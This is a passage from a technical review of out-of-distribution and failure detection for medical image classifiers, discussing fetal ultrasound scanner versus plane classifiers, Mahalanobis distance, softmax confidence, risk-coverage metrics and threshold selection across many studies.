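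The second sceptical reviewer objected that the work contained no new algorithm or theory. The favourable reviewer liked using classifiers of scanner type or patient data as detectors, and did not know of earlier work that did this for confidence-based OOD detection. But this reviewer found the results less surprising than the team did. On the abstention result, the reviewer wrote that one would "absolutely expect" the plane classifier to be better at detecting its own mistakes.

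That is a fair objection to the paper's word "surprisingly", but an expected result can still be worth measuring. The team replies that researchers routinely validate uncertainty scores by testing whether the scores can pick out images from another dataset, even when the purpose is to avoid wrong answers. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which tested a model in use at 73 sites in eight countries, supports this description. It notes that most studies of OOD detection in medical imaging define OOD by attributes chosen beforehand, such as disease type, and rarely try to detect the model's failures.

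The favourable reviewer also noted that the simplest score, the largest softmax probability, was missing. Wong and colleagues replied that they had tried it in early experiments and left it out because it behaved very similarly to entropy. Of the three senior reviewers who considered the reviews and the reply, two recommended acceptance and one recommended rejection for limited novelty.

In each of the team's tests, the definition of OOD was the same for all four tasks, because it depended only on which collection an image came from. Only how well the detectors identified OOD images under that definition varied with the task. The team's remark in the reply that, contrary to intuition, what counts as OOD varied with the task is therefore easy to misread.

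### Weaknesses in the evidence

All 160 models share one architecture and were trained on a single private image collection. The five random starting points capture only how much the results vary when the same network is retrained on the same images. The reported statistical significance therefore does not account for how the results would vary with other patients, hospitals or scanners.

The shifts are also less distinct than their names suggest. BCNatal and SONAI differ in country and patients as well as machines. The African images come from five scanners, two from the Voluson series also used for the training images. According to Sendra-Balcells and colleagues, the Egyptian images are all from the second trimester and the Ugandan ones all from the third, and a fetus looks different at different ages. Two countries supplied no thorax images. A detector can react to any of these differences,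 but in the experiment they are all attributed to image characteristics.

The mix of planes also differs between collections. Brains make up 34% of the SONAI images, a smaller share than in BCNatal's four-plane images but larger than in the African collection. If a plane classifier generally classifies brains with more certainty than femurs, its scores will differ between collections even where the images are equally clear.

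The unfamiliar planes used to test anatomical shift may be easier to recognise than those a clinic has to worry about. An operator searching for the right plane produces many near misses, and Wong and colleagues mention such off-plane images as a reason for studying anatomical shift. But when Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues assembled their "other" class, they left out images of the main planes that their expert had rejected as cropped or otherwise unsuitable. BCNatal (Other) therefore mostly tests whether a detector can recognise a different part of the body, rather than a badly aimed view of the right one.

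A more serious gap is that the team reports accuracy for the plane classifiers but not for the networks that learned the three alternative tasks (scanner, image type and BMI). If the BMI networks barely learned their task, that alone may explain why they were weak detectors. This would fit Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' observation that detection depends heavily on how well a classifier separates its known classes. The comparison between plane and scanner is probably more reliable, since each task clearly gave the best detection on at least one test.

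Several details of the procedure could also matter:

- The team divided all datasets into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test images. If only the last part of the African collection entered the tests, the results for it depend on about 45 images.
- They do not report whether all images of one woman went into the same part. If not, some of the ID test images would resemble training images unusually closely, which would make every OOD set look easier to detect.
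- They do not describe any cropping. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues removed the manufacturer's logo and the on-screen controls before training. If such marks remained in the SONAI images, a scanner classifier could have learned to read the screen layout instead of the texture of the picture.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few methods and that some of their scores reflect both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Researchers usually base OOD detection on epistemic uncertainty, but Wong and colleagues defend the mixture because blur could count as either. The choice may not have mattered much, at least for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. When Mucsányi and colleagues used standard formulas to split the uncertainty of such methods into the two components, the components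 were strongly correlated, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 on ImageNet.

### The search for a replication

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-task comparison. The team released its code but cannot share the SONAI images for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

A similar experiment is possible with public data, because Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues label each Spanish image with its plane, machine and operator. Researchers could train one network on planes and another on machines, withhold one machine, and use its images as an image-quality shift within the same hospitals. They would have to choose the machine carefully, because one operator apparently took all the Aloka images. The Aloka scanner and the third operator have identical counts (270 patients and 3,560 images), so a detector could be reacting to the scanner or to the operator.

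Two studies from 2026 found a similar pattern with other methods. One of them, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, without training it on the classes being tested. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images of colon tissue, the detector wrongly accepted only 0.35% of images from unrelated domains, but it accepted 100% of the colon images from unseen classes. On other tissue images and on photographs of food, it accepted about 89% of images from unseen classes. This is an extreme version of the contrast between scanner and plane classifiers, since features that are excellent for detecting a change of source can be useless for detecting a new class from the same source.

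Anthony and colleagues varied the images instead of the task. For a classifier of skin lesions, which are mostly reddish, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for detecting red ink marks on the skin than for black ones. Most of the 40 methods they tested showed similar gaps. Here too, detection depended on which features the classifier had learned to use, although the study did not compare different sets of labels for the same images.

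Researchers studying fetal planes have paid little attention to these questions. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* reviews 78 studies of explanations or uncertainty published between January 2015 and April 2026. Only 19 reported calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and only 14 reported any form of abstention by the model. The median gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 on images from the original source and 0.17 on shifted images. The best systems had an error rate below 1% when they answered on 80% of images. The review reports no findings on the choice of base task.

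These figures warrant some caution because several of the review's references do not match the statements they are cited for. For example, the review cites Sendra-Balcells and colleagues as a study of a foundation model trained on millions of unlabelled ultrasound frames, but they trained an ordinary classifier on labelled images.

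## Why the training task decides which shifts a detector can see

In the fetal ultrasound experiment, detectors built on scanner classifiers were best at recognising images from new sources, while those built on plane classifiers were best at recognising new planes from the familiar source. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the features that classifiers learn for each task. The definitions of covariate and semantic shift suggest a related reason, which the paper does not give. A new scanner is a semantic shift for a scanner classifier but only a covariate shift for a plane classifier, and the reverse is true of an unfamiliar plane. Each detector may therefore have been best at recognising images outside its classifier's list of classes.

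The results for the other two base tasks, classifying the mother's BMI group and the DICOM image type, fit this explanation. A new scanner or an unfamiliar plane doesn't change the BMI group and usually doesn't change the image type, so both are covariate shifts for these classifiers. Neither classifier ranked first on any of the four test sets. But networks that had barely learned their tasks would have given the same result.

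### Which scanners were new

The explanation applies to the two public collections only if their scanners were missing from the training classes, which were GE's Voluson S, V830 and E10. Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues collected BCNatal in Spain with six machines: three Voluson E6, one Voluson S8, one Voluson S10 and one Aloka. The E6 and the Aloka are new classes, but the S8 and S10 may not be, because Wong and colleagues do not specify which machines their "Voluson S" class contains. For a scanner classifier, BCNatal may therefore mix known and unknown classes.

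The African collection more clearly includes images from scanners not used in training. *Contrastive prototype federated learning against noisy labels in fetal standard plane detection* lists its manufacturers as GE, Siemens, Edan, Mindray and Aloka, and only GE supplied scanners for the training images. The African images were easier to detect than the Spanish ones, which may be because more of them came from unknown scanners, but their lower quality could also explain the difference.

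Researchers could separate the two explanations with the Spanish images, since each image is labelled with its scanner. If the list of classes matters, a scanner-based detector should give higher scores to the Aloka and E6 images than to those from the S8 and S10.

Even so, an image outside the list can be hard to detect. Most detectors do poorly on unseen chest diseases, for example, although these are outside a disease classifier's list. The list matters mainly because it determines which features the network has to learn.

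### One shift measured by two networks

A small example shows how much the features can matter. Each image has two numbers, texture t and anatomy a, which vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in the training images. A plane classifier relies mainly on anatomy, so it computes the feature a + 0.1t, which keeps only a tenth of the variation in texture. A scanner classifier computes t + 0.1a. Both features have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1.

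If a new scanner shifts the texture by 4 standard deviations and leaves the anatomy unchanged, the plane classifier's feature moves by 0.4, which is well within normal variation, and the scanner classifier's feature moves by 4. If an unfamiliar plane shifts the anatomy by 4 standard deviations instead, the two values swap. The table also gives the AUROC for a detector that scores each image by its feature's distance from the training average, assuming all the values are normally distributed.

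| Shift | Plane classifier: distance | AUROC | Scanner classifier: distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner (texture moves by 4) | 0.4 | 0.52 | 4 | 0.995 |
| Unfamiliar plane (anatomy moves by 4) | 4 | 0.995 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The plane classifier fails on the new scanner because it mixes the weak trace of texture with anatomy. If it kept 0.1t as a separate feature, the Mahalanobis distance would divide that feature by its small spread of 0.1, and the new scanner would again be 4 standard deviations away. This may help explain why detectors that use a network's early layers, such as MDSEns, are much better at detecting new scanners. Later layers are more likely to have mixed texture with other information.

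Even when the network keeps a feature, a detector can miss a shift in it because the other features also vary. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features in its last layer. If one of them shifts by 4 standard deviations while the other 511 vary independently as usual, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance is only about 0.64.

### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that this problem affects every detector built on an ordinary classifier. Training favors features that separate the known classes, and the features that would reveal an unfamiliar image may be useless for that purpose. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect photographs of dogs. It reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of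 dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs. The surgical classifier that barely responded to medium smoke may be a similar case.

Another problem with scores based on the classifier's output is that they measure doubt about the label rather than about the image's origin. Ensembles and similar methods try to avoid this by measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited images of the known classes, it would disappear, even though images from other classes would still exist. In a small test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training images made such a method worse at OOD detection, until it performed about as well as an ordinary network.

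To find out whether the features or the score were at fault, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from networks that classify ImageNet photographs, then tested it on new examples. It still made mistakes on the harder OOD sets. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC for detecting new classes that resemble the known ones was below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't. But an actual detector has to work without any of these labelled OOD examples.

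Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features, as in the example with 512 features. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to select the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set were not the best for another. In one network, the 32 directions chosen for new object classes improved detection of those classes but worsened detection of photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Tuning a detector to recognise a new scanner could therefore make it worse at recognising new anatomy.

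Adding an "other" class to the classifier has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other" but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. By analogy, a fetal plane classifier whose "other" class contains mostly images of the cervix may not recognise a badly aimed view of the brain as "other".

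The same paper gives a strong reason to build the detector on a separate network. Developers deliberately make classifiers insensitive to changes in appearance, for example by altering the brightness of training images at random. The better a plane classifier performs on images from a new scanner, the less its output should reveal about the scanner. A separate network trained to recognise scanners does not need to be insensitive to these changes.

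However, a network can learn features that its task doesn't require. Most large pathology networks group slides by scanner, although nobody trained them to do so. Therefore, only a test can show whether a given plane classifier has kept information about scanners.

### Why red ink is easier to detect than black ink

Anthony and colleagues found that detection also depends on how closely an artefact resembles the region that the classifier relies on. They call this the "Invisible Gorilla Effect", after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. The gap between red and black ink on skin images comes from their study, which tested 40 methods in 3,795 configurations on skin images, chest X-rays, and images of metal nuts and pills. For the skin tests, they trained a network to tell malignant from benign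 lesions on images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then used images with ink or colour charts as the OOD set.

The photographs with red marks might also differ from the others in some way unrelated to colour, so the team recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a skin lesion. The Mahalanobis distance detected the lesion-coloured versions with an AUROC of 0.961 and the black versions with 0.938, compared with 0.967 for the original reddish charts and 0.954 for the other originals. The effect of colour therefore seems real, but on charts it was only one or two percentage points, which makes the 31.5% gap between red and black ink an extreme case.

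Across the original skin images, methods that use a network's hidden layers lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the artefact's colour differed from that of the lesions, while methods based on the output or the last layer lost 1.5. The smaller loss does not make the second group better overall, since none of its 13 methods exceeded 0.77 on the charts. However, which detector scores best can depend on the colour of the ink. On green, purple and black ink, nine of the 13 exceeded 0.70, while the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.64.

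The most direct test of the classifier's role used chest X-rays. Anthony and colleagues trained some networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, and others on copies of the same X-rays in which they had darkened the heart. The OOD images had a small square at a random position, and the team varied its brightness. For networks trained on bright hearts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For those trained on dark hearts, it was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. Both sets of networks had the same diagnosis to learn and were tested with the same squares, so the difference must come from the change to the training images.

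It is less certain that the classification task is responsible. Darkening the heart changes the region the classifier relies on, but it also changes what a typical training image looks like. Anthony and colleagues tested five detectors that do not use the lesion classifier, and three of them lost more than 10 percentage points on artefacts of dissimilar colours. Those detectors were not trained to tell malignant from benign lesions, so part of the effect probably comes from the images themselves.

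The team suggests that changing an artefact's colour mostly moves the network's features along the directions in which they vary most. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, so even a large difference in colour would add little to the score. In one layer of the skin classifier, directions with more variance did tend to be more sensitive to the artefact's colour (rank correlation 0.47). This supports the explanation but leaves much of the pattern unexplained.

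Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. The first changed the colours of the training images at random. Strong changes cut the gap between similar and dissimilar ink from 15.5 to 10.3 percentage points for a detector based on nearest neighbours, but widened it from 6.1 to 9.8 for another method and lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 percentage points. The second removed the five directions most sensitive to artefact colour before computing the score. Anthony and colleagues identified these directions using colour charts, and removing them narrowed the gap on ink for several methods. It is encouraging that the directions carried over from one artefact to another, but a developer needs examples of coloured artefacts to find them.

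### Detectors built without the clinical task

If a classifier's task makes it discard information useful for detection, a developer could build the detector from something else, most simply the brightness of the image. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) make a histogram of how much of a scan falls into each of a series of brightness ranges. They compress the histogram slightly and compare it with those of the training scans. The scan's out-of-distribution score can be the distance from its histogram to the nearest training histogram.

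They compared this with six methods from the literature on 13 shifts. The best of the six compares singular values, which summarise the features of the network that outlines the tumours or nodules. The table shows some of the results. Each number is the share of shifted scans that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar scans. Guessing would give 0.95.

| Shift | Intensity histogram | Singular values of features |
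|---|---|---|
| Chest CT to head CT | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chest CT to abdominal CT | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Chest CT, patients with COVID-19 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Chest CT, new scanners | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Brain MRI, new scanners | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brain MRI, another type of tumour | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brain MRI, simulated patient movement | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Over all 13 shifts, the histogram wrongly accepted 25% of the shifted scans and the singular values 31%. The histogram did much better when patient movement blurred an MRI scan, but much worse when the scan showed the abdomen instead of the chest. This is probably because a histogram discards the position of every point in the scan, so turning a scan upside down would leave it unchanged. The histogram also missed most of the scans from new CT scanners, so avoiding training on the clinical task doesn't guarantee that a detector can recognise a change of source.

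The perfect score on another type of brain tumour looks suspicious. Vasiliuk and colleagues matched the MRI type and scanner model to the training scans so that the disease would be the main difference. But they warn that the histogram's near-perfect results show that some of these shifts are trivial changes in brightness. Success on this test therefore does not show that a detector can recognise a new tumour.

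Hand-designed features can include shape as well as brightness. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), researchers at VUNO, a medical AI company, used 39 such features to separate ordinary photographs of the retina from other images. A set of 100 decision trees using these features classified 61,143 images with an AUROC of 1.000, the same as a ResNet-18. The most useful features included whether the visible area was round and whether the corners were dark. The trees took 31 milliseconds per image and the ResNet-18 took 183, but loading the network and the image took up 173 of those. Keeping the network in memory would remove most or all of the trees' speed advantage.

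This detector is trained to tell retinal photographs from labelled examples of other images, such as chest X-rays, skin photographs and endoscopy. The non-retinal images in the external test were skin and endoscopy images, so it did not test the detector on a kind of image that was missing from training. The VUNO team also acknowledges that its data may not cover photographs taken with handheld cameras or smartphones. A poor smartphone photograph of the retina could still be round with dark corners. The detector is well suited to stopping a chest X-ray from reaching a retinal classifier, but there is no evidence that it would detect images from a new retinal camera.

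Large pretrained networks offer a much wider range of features. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* uses networks trained to match pathology images with text. For each known class, such as a type of lung cancer, the method averages the features of one example slide and of a short written description to get a prototype. The less a new slide resembles its closest prototype, the higher its out-of-distribution score. The method doesn't require training a lung-cancer classifier, but the prototypes still depend on the list of known classes.

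The method outperformed 40 others on average. With two common lung cancers as the known classes, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.99 for cancers of other organs, about 0.97 for non-cancerous lung conditions and 0.87 for rare lung cancers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.80 for the rare cancers. The slides of rare cancers and non-cancerous conditions came from different collections than those of the known cancers, and this difference may have made them easier to detect.

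The only change of appearance in these tests was a different stain, and a detector that used only text descriptions could fail badly on it. In one test, the known slides had a special stain that marks particular proteins, and the OOD slides were brain tumours with the standard stain. The text prototypes had an AUROC of 0.147, which means that the detector usually rated the OOD slides as more familiar than the known ones. With example slides instead of text, the AUROC was above 0.999. A description such as "lung adenocarcinoma" specifies the disease but not the stain, so a detector that relies on it has no direct information about which stain to expect. The tests did not include the known lung cancers on a new scanner, so they do not show whether the detector would flag such slides.

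A generative model learns to imitate the training images without using classes, but a more accurate model of those images is not always a better detector. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which ID values follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data scores values far from 0 on either side as suspect, and reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 scores larger values as more suspect, which happens to be the direction of the OOD data, and reaches 0.92.

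Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to get more information from a generative model by using many measurements. They start with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from training images. The detector works as follows:

1. Add noise to a new image at several levels of strength.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise at each level.
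3. Compare the noisy and cleaned images by pixel differences, structure, texture, fine detail and similarity in the features of another network.
4. Combine all these measurements into one list, and flag the image if the list is unusual compared with those of ID images.

On ImageNet, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the best of the ordinary detectors. On small photographs it reached 0.83, slightly below the 0.84 of the Mahalanobis distance. The long list of measurements was more useful for telling kinds of shift apart. A small network that received these measurements, trained on labelled examples of each kind, identified the right one for 62% of the ImageNet test images, compared with 34% for a similar network that received the scores of all the ordinary detectors. A hospital could use such information to tell a dirty lens from a new disease, but Jaziri and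 colleagues tested only photographs and tables of data, not medical images. They also warn that comparing images through another network carries over that network's blind spots, so they added fixed measures of texture and detail.

In the study by Anthony and colleagues, a diffusion model scored by pixel differences was the only one of 40 methods that did not get worse on dissimilar colours in any of the three skin tests. This makes it a promising basis for detecting artefacts, but does not show that it would recognise a new scanner or disease.

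### Why no detector covers every shift

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no detector trained only on in-distribution (ID) images is guaranteed to work without some assumption about the OOD images it will encounter. This holds even with unlimited ID images and no overlap between the two groups. Any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between ID and OOD.

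Reliable detection is possible if a minimum distance separates ID images from OOD images. If every OOD image is more than a distance τ from all possible ID images, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It then never accepts an OOD image, and with enough training images it accepts almost every ID image. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data often have helpful properties like this one.

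The base task affects whether such a gap exists, because it determines how the network measures distance. In the example with texture and anatomy, images from the same new scanner are ten times as far from the training images in one network as in the other. But for some shifts, a gap may not exist in any network. A knee X-ray is clearly different from a chest X-ray, but an operator can tilt an ultrasound probe gradually from the standard plane to a useless one, and every position in between produces an image.

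## Whether flagging shifted images prevents wrong predictions

In an invented example, a fetal plane classifier receives 800 images from a known scanner and 200 from a new one. It mislabels 80 of the images from the known scanner and 40 from the new one, so if it answers on every image, 12% of its answers are wrong. If a perfect detector of the new scanner is used to withhold answers on all 200 new images, 10% of the remaining answers are still wrong. If another score is used to select 200 images to withhold, and these include 90 of the 120 errors, 30 of the remaining 800 answers are wrong, or 3.75%.

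Both detectors withhold 200 answers and leave the clinic with 800. The scanner detector withholds 40 wrong answers and 160 correct ones, while the other score withholds 90 wrong answers and 110 correct ones. But the second score, which prevents more errors, might flag only 60 of the 200 new images and so do poorly in a test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

### Scoring a detector by the classifier's failures

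Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector and found that it still missed errors. Like them, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a test should measure how well a score catches the classifier's failures. They add that the test should evaluate the classifier and the score together, because many scores require changing how the classifier is trained, which changes the errors it makes. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, and so get a better AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

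They therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Risk is the error rate on the images that the model answers, and AURC averages it over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC equals one minus AUAC if both are averaged the same way. In the example with 1,000 images, refusing images at random gives an AURC of 12%. The perfect scanner detector gives about 10.2% if it orders the images from each scanner at random. A score that ranks all 120 errors as the most suspect gives about 0.75%.

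One of their comparisons shows why the joint measure matters. ConfidNet is an additional network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. On a set of small photographs, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than softmax confidence averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better (lower) AURC, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

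Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from four research fields on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The shifts included image corruption, new hospitals, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, performed best overall. It was best or close to best on familiar images and on every kind of shift except new classes. On tissue slides from a new hospital, for example, its AURC with a large pretrained network was 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. With a smaller network, ConfidNet did slightly better than softmax on these slides (13.2% against 14.3%).

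Methods designed for OOD detection did best on new classes from a very different context. Even there, the test was favourable to them, because Jaeger and colleagues kept the focus on new classes by removing the familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. A clinic would still have to deal with those errors.

Rounding may also have made softmax confidence look worse than it is in some earlier comparisons. When a network is very confident, the computer can round many different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For one network, storing the numbers with more digits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

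*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) describes AURC's own weakness, the heavy weight it gives to high-confidence errors. Such an error stays among the answered images at nearly every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is one of very few answers. With 1,000 images, an error at the top of the confidence ranking adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle.

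Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of undetected errors by all images instead of only the answered ones. The error at the top then counts about twice as much as the one in the middle. On five of six datasets, this changed which three of the 13 methods ranked highest. In one test, the errors made with the highest confidence were mostly on ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures, so a few bad labels can decide a ranking by AURC. AUAC is sensitive to bad labels in the same way. Wong and colleagues relied on AUAC to find that plane classifiers are better than scanner classifiers at deciding when to abstain.

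### Medical tests in 2022 and 2023

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including images of kidney cells and photographs of the retina. They added no shifts, but the test images of colon tissue came from different clinics than the training images. No score consistently beat softmax confidence, which separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset.

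Several of the other scores had done well in earlier work on OOD detection. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that better OOD detection does not necessarily improve error detection on familiar images. They did not measure OOD detection themselves, so this conclusion relies partly on other people's results.

They deliberately avoided risk-coverage measures, because these also improve when the classifier itself is more accurate, as an ensemble usually is. Jaeger and colleagues made the opposite choice. Risk-coverage measures suit a clinic choosing a complete system, which needs to know how many errors get through. A researcher comparing scores for one classifier instead needs to know how well each score ranks that classifier's errors.

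Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added corruption, acquisition and manifestation shifts to four biomedical tasks. Corruption included blur, noise and changes in brightness. Acquisition shift meant a new clinic, image collection or laboratory batch, and manifestation shift meant an unseen variant of a disease. The table gives the AURC of plain softmax confidence, in per cent.

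| Task | No shift | Corruption | Acquisition shift | Manifestation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions (dermoscopy) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

Bungert and colleagues found that none of the other methods they tested beat softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts, though averaging that confidence over dropout runs helped somewhat. They concluded that none of the systems was reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use.

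The skin results show how much the kind of shift matters. The classifier, which labeled lesions as benign or malignant, had an AURC of 0.8% on images from new clinics. Even if its errors were ranked perfectly, an AURC that low requires at least 87% of its labels to be correct. A detector that refused every image from a new clinic would therefore have discarded mostly correct answers.

For the manifestation shift, the researchers withheld two types of lesion from training: keratosis-like lesions, which are benign, and actinic keratosis, which they counted as malignant. An AURC of 49.3% means that about half the answers were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Even the best of the nine methods had an AURC of 45.5%. Detecting these lesions as unfamiliar would have prevented many errors. But "benign" and "malignant" are still valid labels for them, so a detector that strictly follows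 the label definition of OOD should not flag them.

### Why one method can suit one hospital and fail another

The averages in the table don't show the large differences between clinics. In the skin test, a method that trains the classifier to produce a separate confidence estimate beat all the others when the new images came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, but it did poorly when they came from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona.

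Bungert and colleagues' analysis of the New York images suggests a possible cause, though they do not establish it. Some malignant lesions there were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training images, so they resembled familiar benign ones. The network placed them deep among the benign lesions, where confidence scores are unlikely to be low. At another clinic, the errors may lie closer to the boundary between the two classes, where they are easier to detect from the score. The training images also differed between the two tests, because each test withheld one clinic's images and left the other's in the training set.

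Shifts of the same type can have opposite effects on how well a method works. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout made results worse when the researchers darkened the images and better when they brightened them.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found an error signal that reversed between hospitals. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, they used a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced an answer. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped to tell correctly reported findings from false ones.

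For one network, concentration on the chest identified correct answers with an AUROC of 0.48 at the NIH and 0.62 in Hanoi. In a combined detector fitted on NIH images, stronger concentration counted slightly against an answer. Adding this signal made the detector worse in Hanoi, where stronger concentration was a sign that the answer was right.

Much of the reversal probably came from a difference in the mix of findings between the hospitals. Within single findings, the signal was close to chance at both sites. But the network predicted a different mix of findings at each hospital, and the findings varied in how often they were wrong and how concentrated their maps typically were. A detector can therefore fail at a new hospital because the patients have different conditions, even if the images of each condition look the same.

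### What later tests add

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured OOD detection and error detection in the same experiment. They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then used images with these marks as the OOD set. For one network on the ultrasound images, the results were:

| Score | AUROC for detecting annotated images | AUROC for detecting errors |
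|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The better score for detecting the shift was only slightly above chance at detecting errors. The pattern was similar on skin images, although the gap in error detection was smaller (0.62 against 0.64 for the same type of network). Softmax confidence detected the marks poorly, partly because a ruler or annotation can make a classifier more confident.

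In the chest X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues also found that confidence was the most reliable sign of an error, but a modest one. They measured confidence as the distance between a network's output and the threshold for reporting a finding. It detected falsely reported findings with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's reported findings lowered the share of false ones from 57% to 42%.

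*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) proposes looking for predictions that are confident but change when the image is slightly altered, and reports that confidence and OOD scores miss them. Chapagai and colleagues tested a simple signal of this kind, how closely a network's answers on an X-ray and its mirror image agree. It did about as well as confidence for one network at Stanford, but confidence was the best single signal in the other five combinations of network and site.

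Feature distance does not seem to detect errors better than softmax confidence when there is no shift. On small everyday photographs, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports an error-detection AUROC of 0.92 for softmax confidence and 0.82 for the distance to the predicted class. Adding the distance to a combination of softmax confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. The experiment used one network, trained once. Its distance measure ignores correlations between features, so the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for them, might have done better.

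### Choosing a threshold before the shift arrives

AUROC and AURC summarise performance over all thresholds, but a clinic has to choose one threshold before it knows which shifts it will face. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each OOD dataset. They tested ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence, on a classifier of small photographs. ODIN missed 18.5% of photographs of house numbers when its threshold was tailored to them, but 50.9% when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

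This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the tailored threshold also raised false alarms on 18.5% of familiar images instead of 5%. A third threshold, tuned on a different set of unfamiliar photographs, did about as well as the tailored one, missing 17.0% of the house numbers with 19.6% false alarms. But the clinic would get that many false alarms even when the shift was easier to detect. On another OOD dataset, a tailored threshold missed 4.7% of the OOD images with 4.7% false alarms, while the third threshold still produced 19.6%. With a second detector, the 95% rule worked as well on the house numbers as a tailored threshold.

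*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to set the threshold at which a monitor flags a classifier's likely errors. The study tested 24 monitors, each against nine threats that included new classes, corrupted images and adversarial attacks. Thresholds were tuned on familiar images, either alone or with examples of the expected threat, other threats, or both. Adding examples of the expected threat gave the best results. Without those examples, tuning on familiar images alone worked better than adding examples of other threats.

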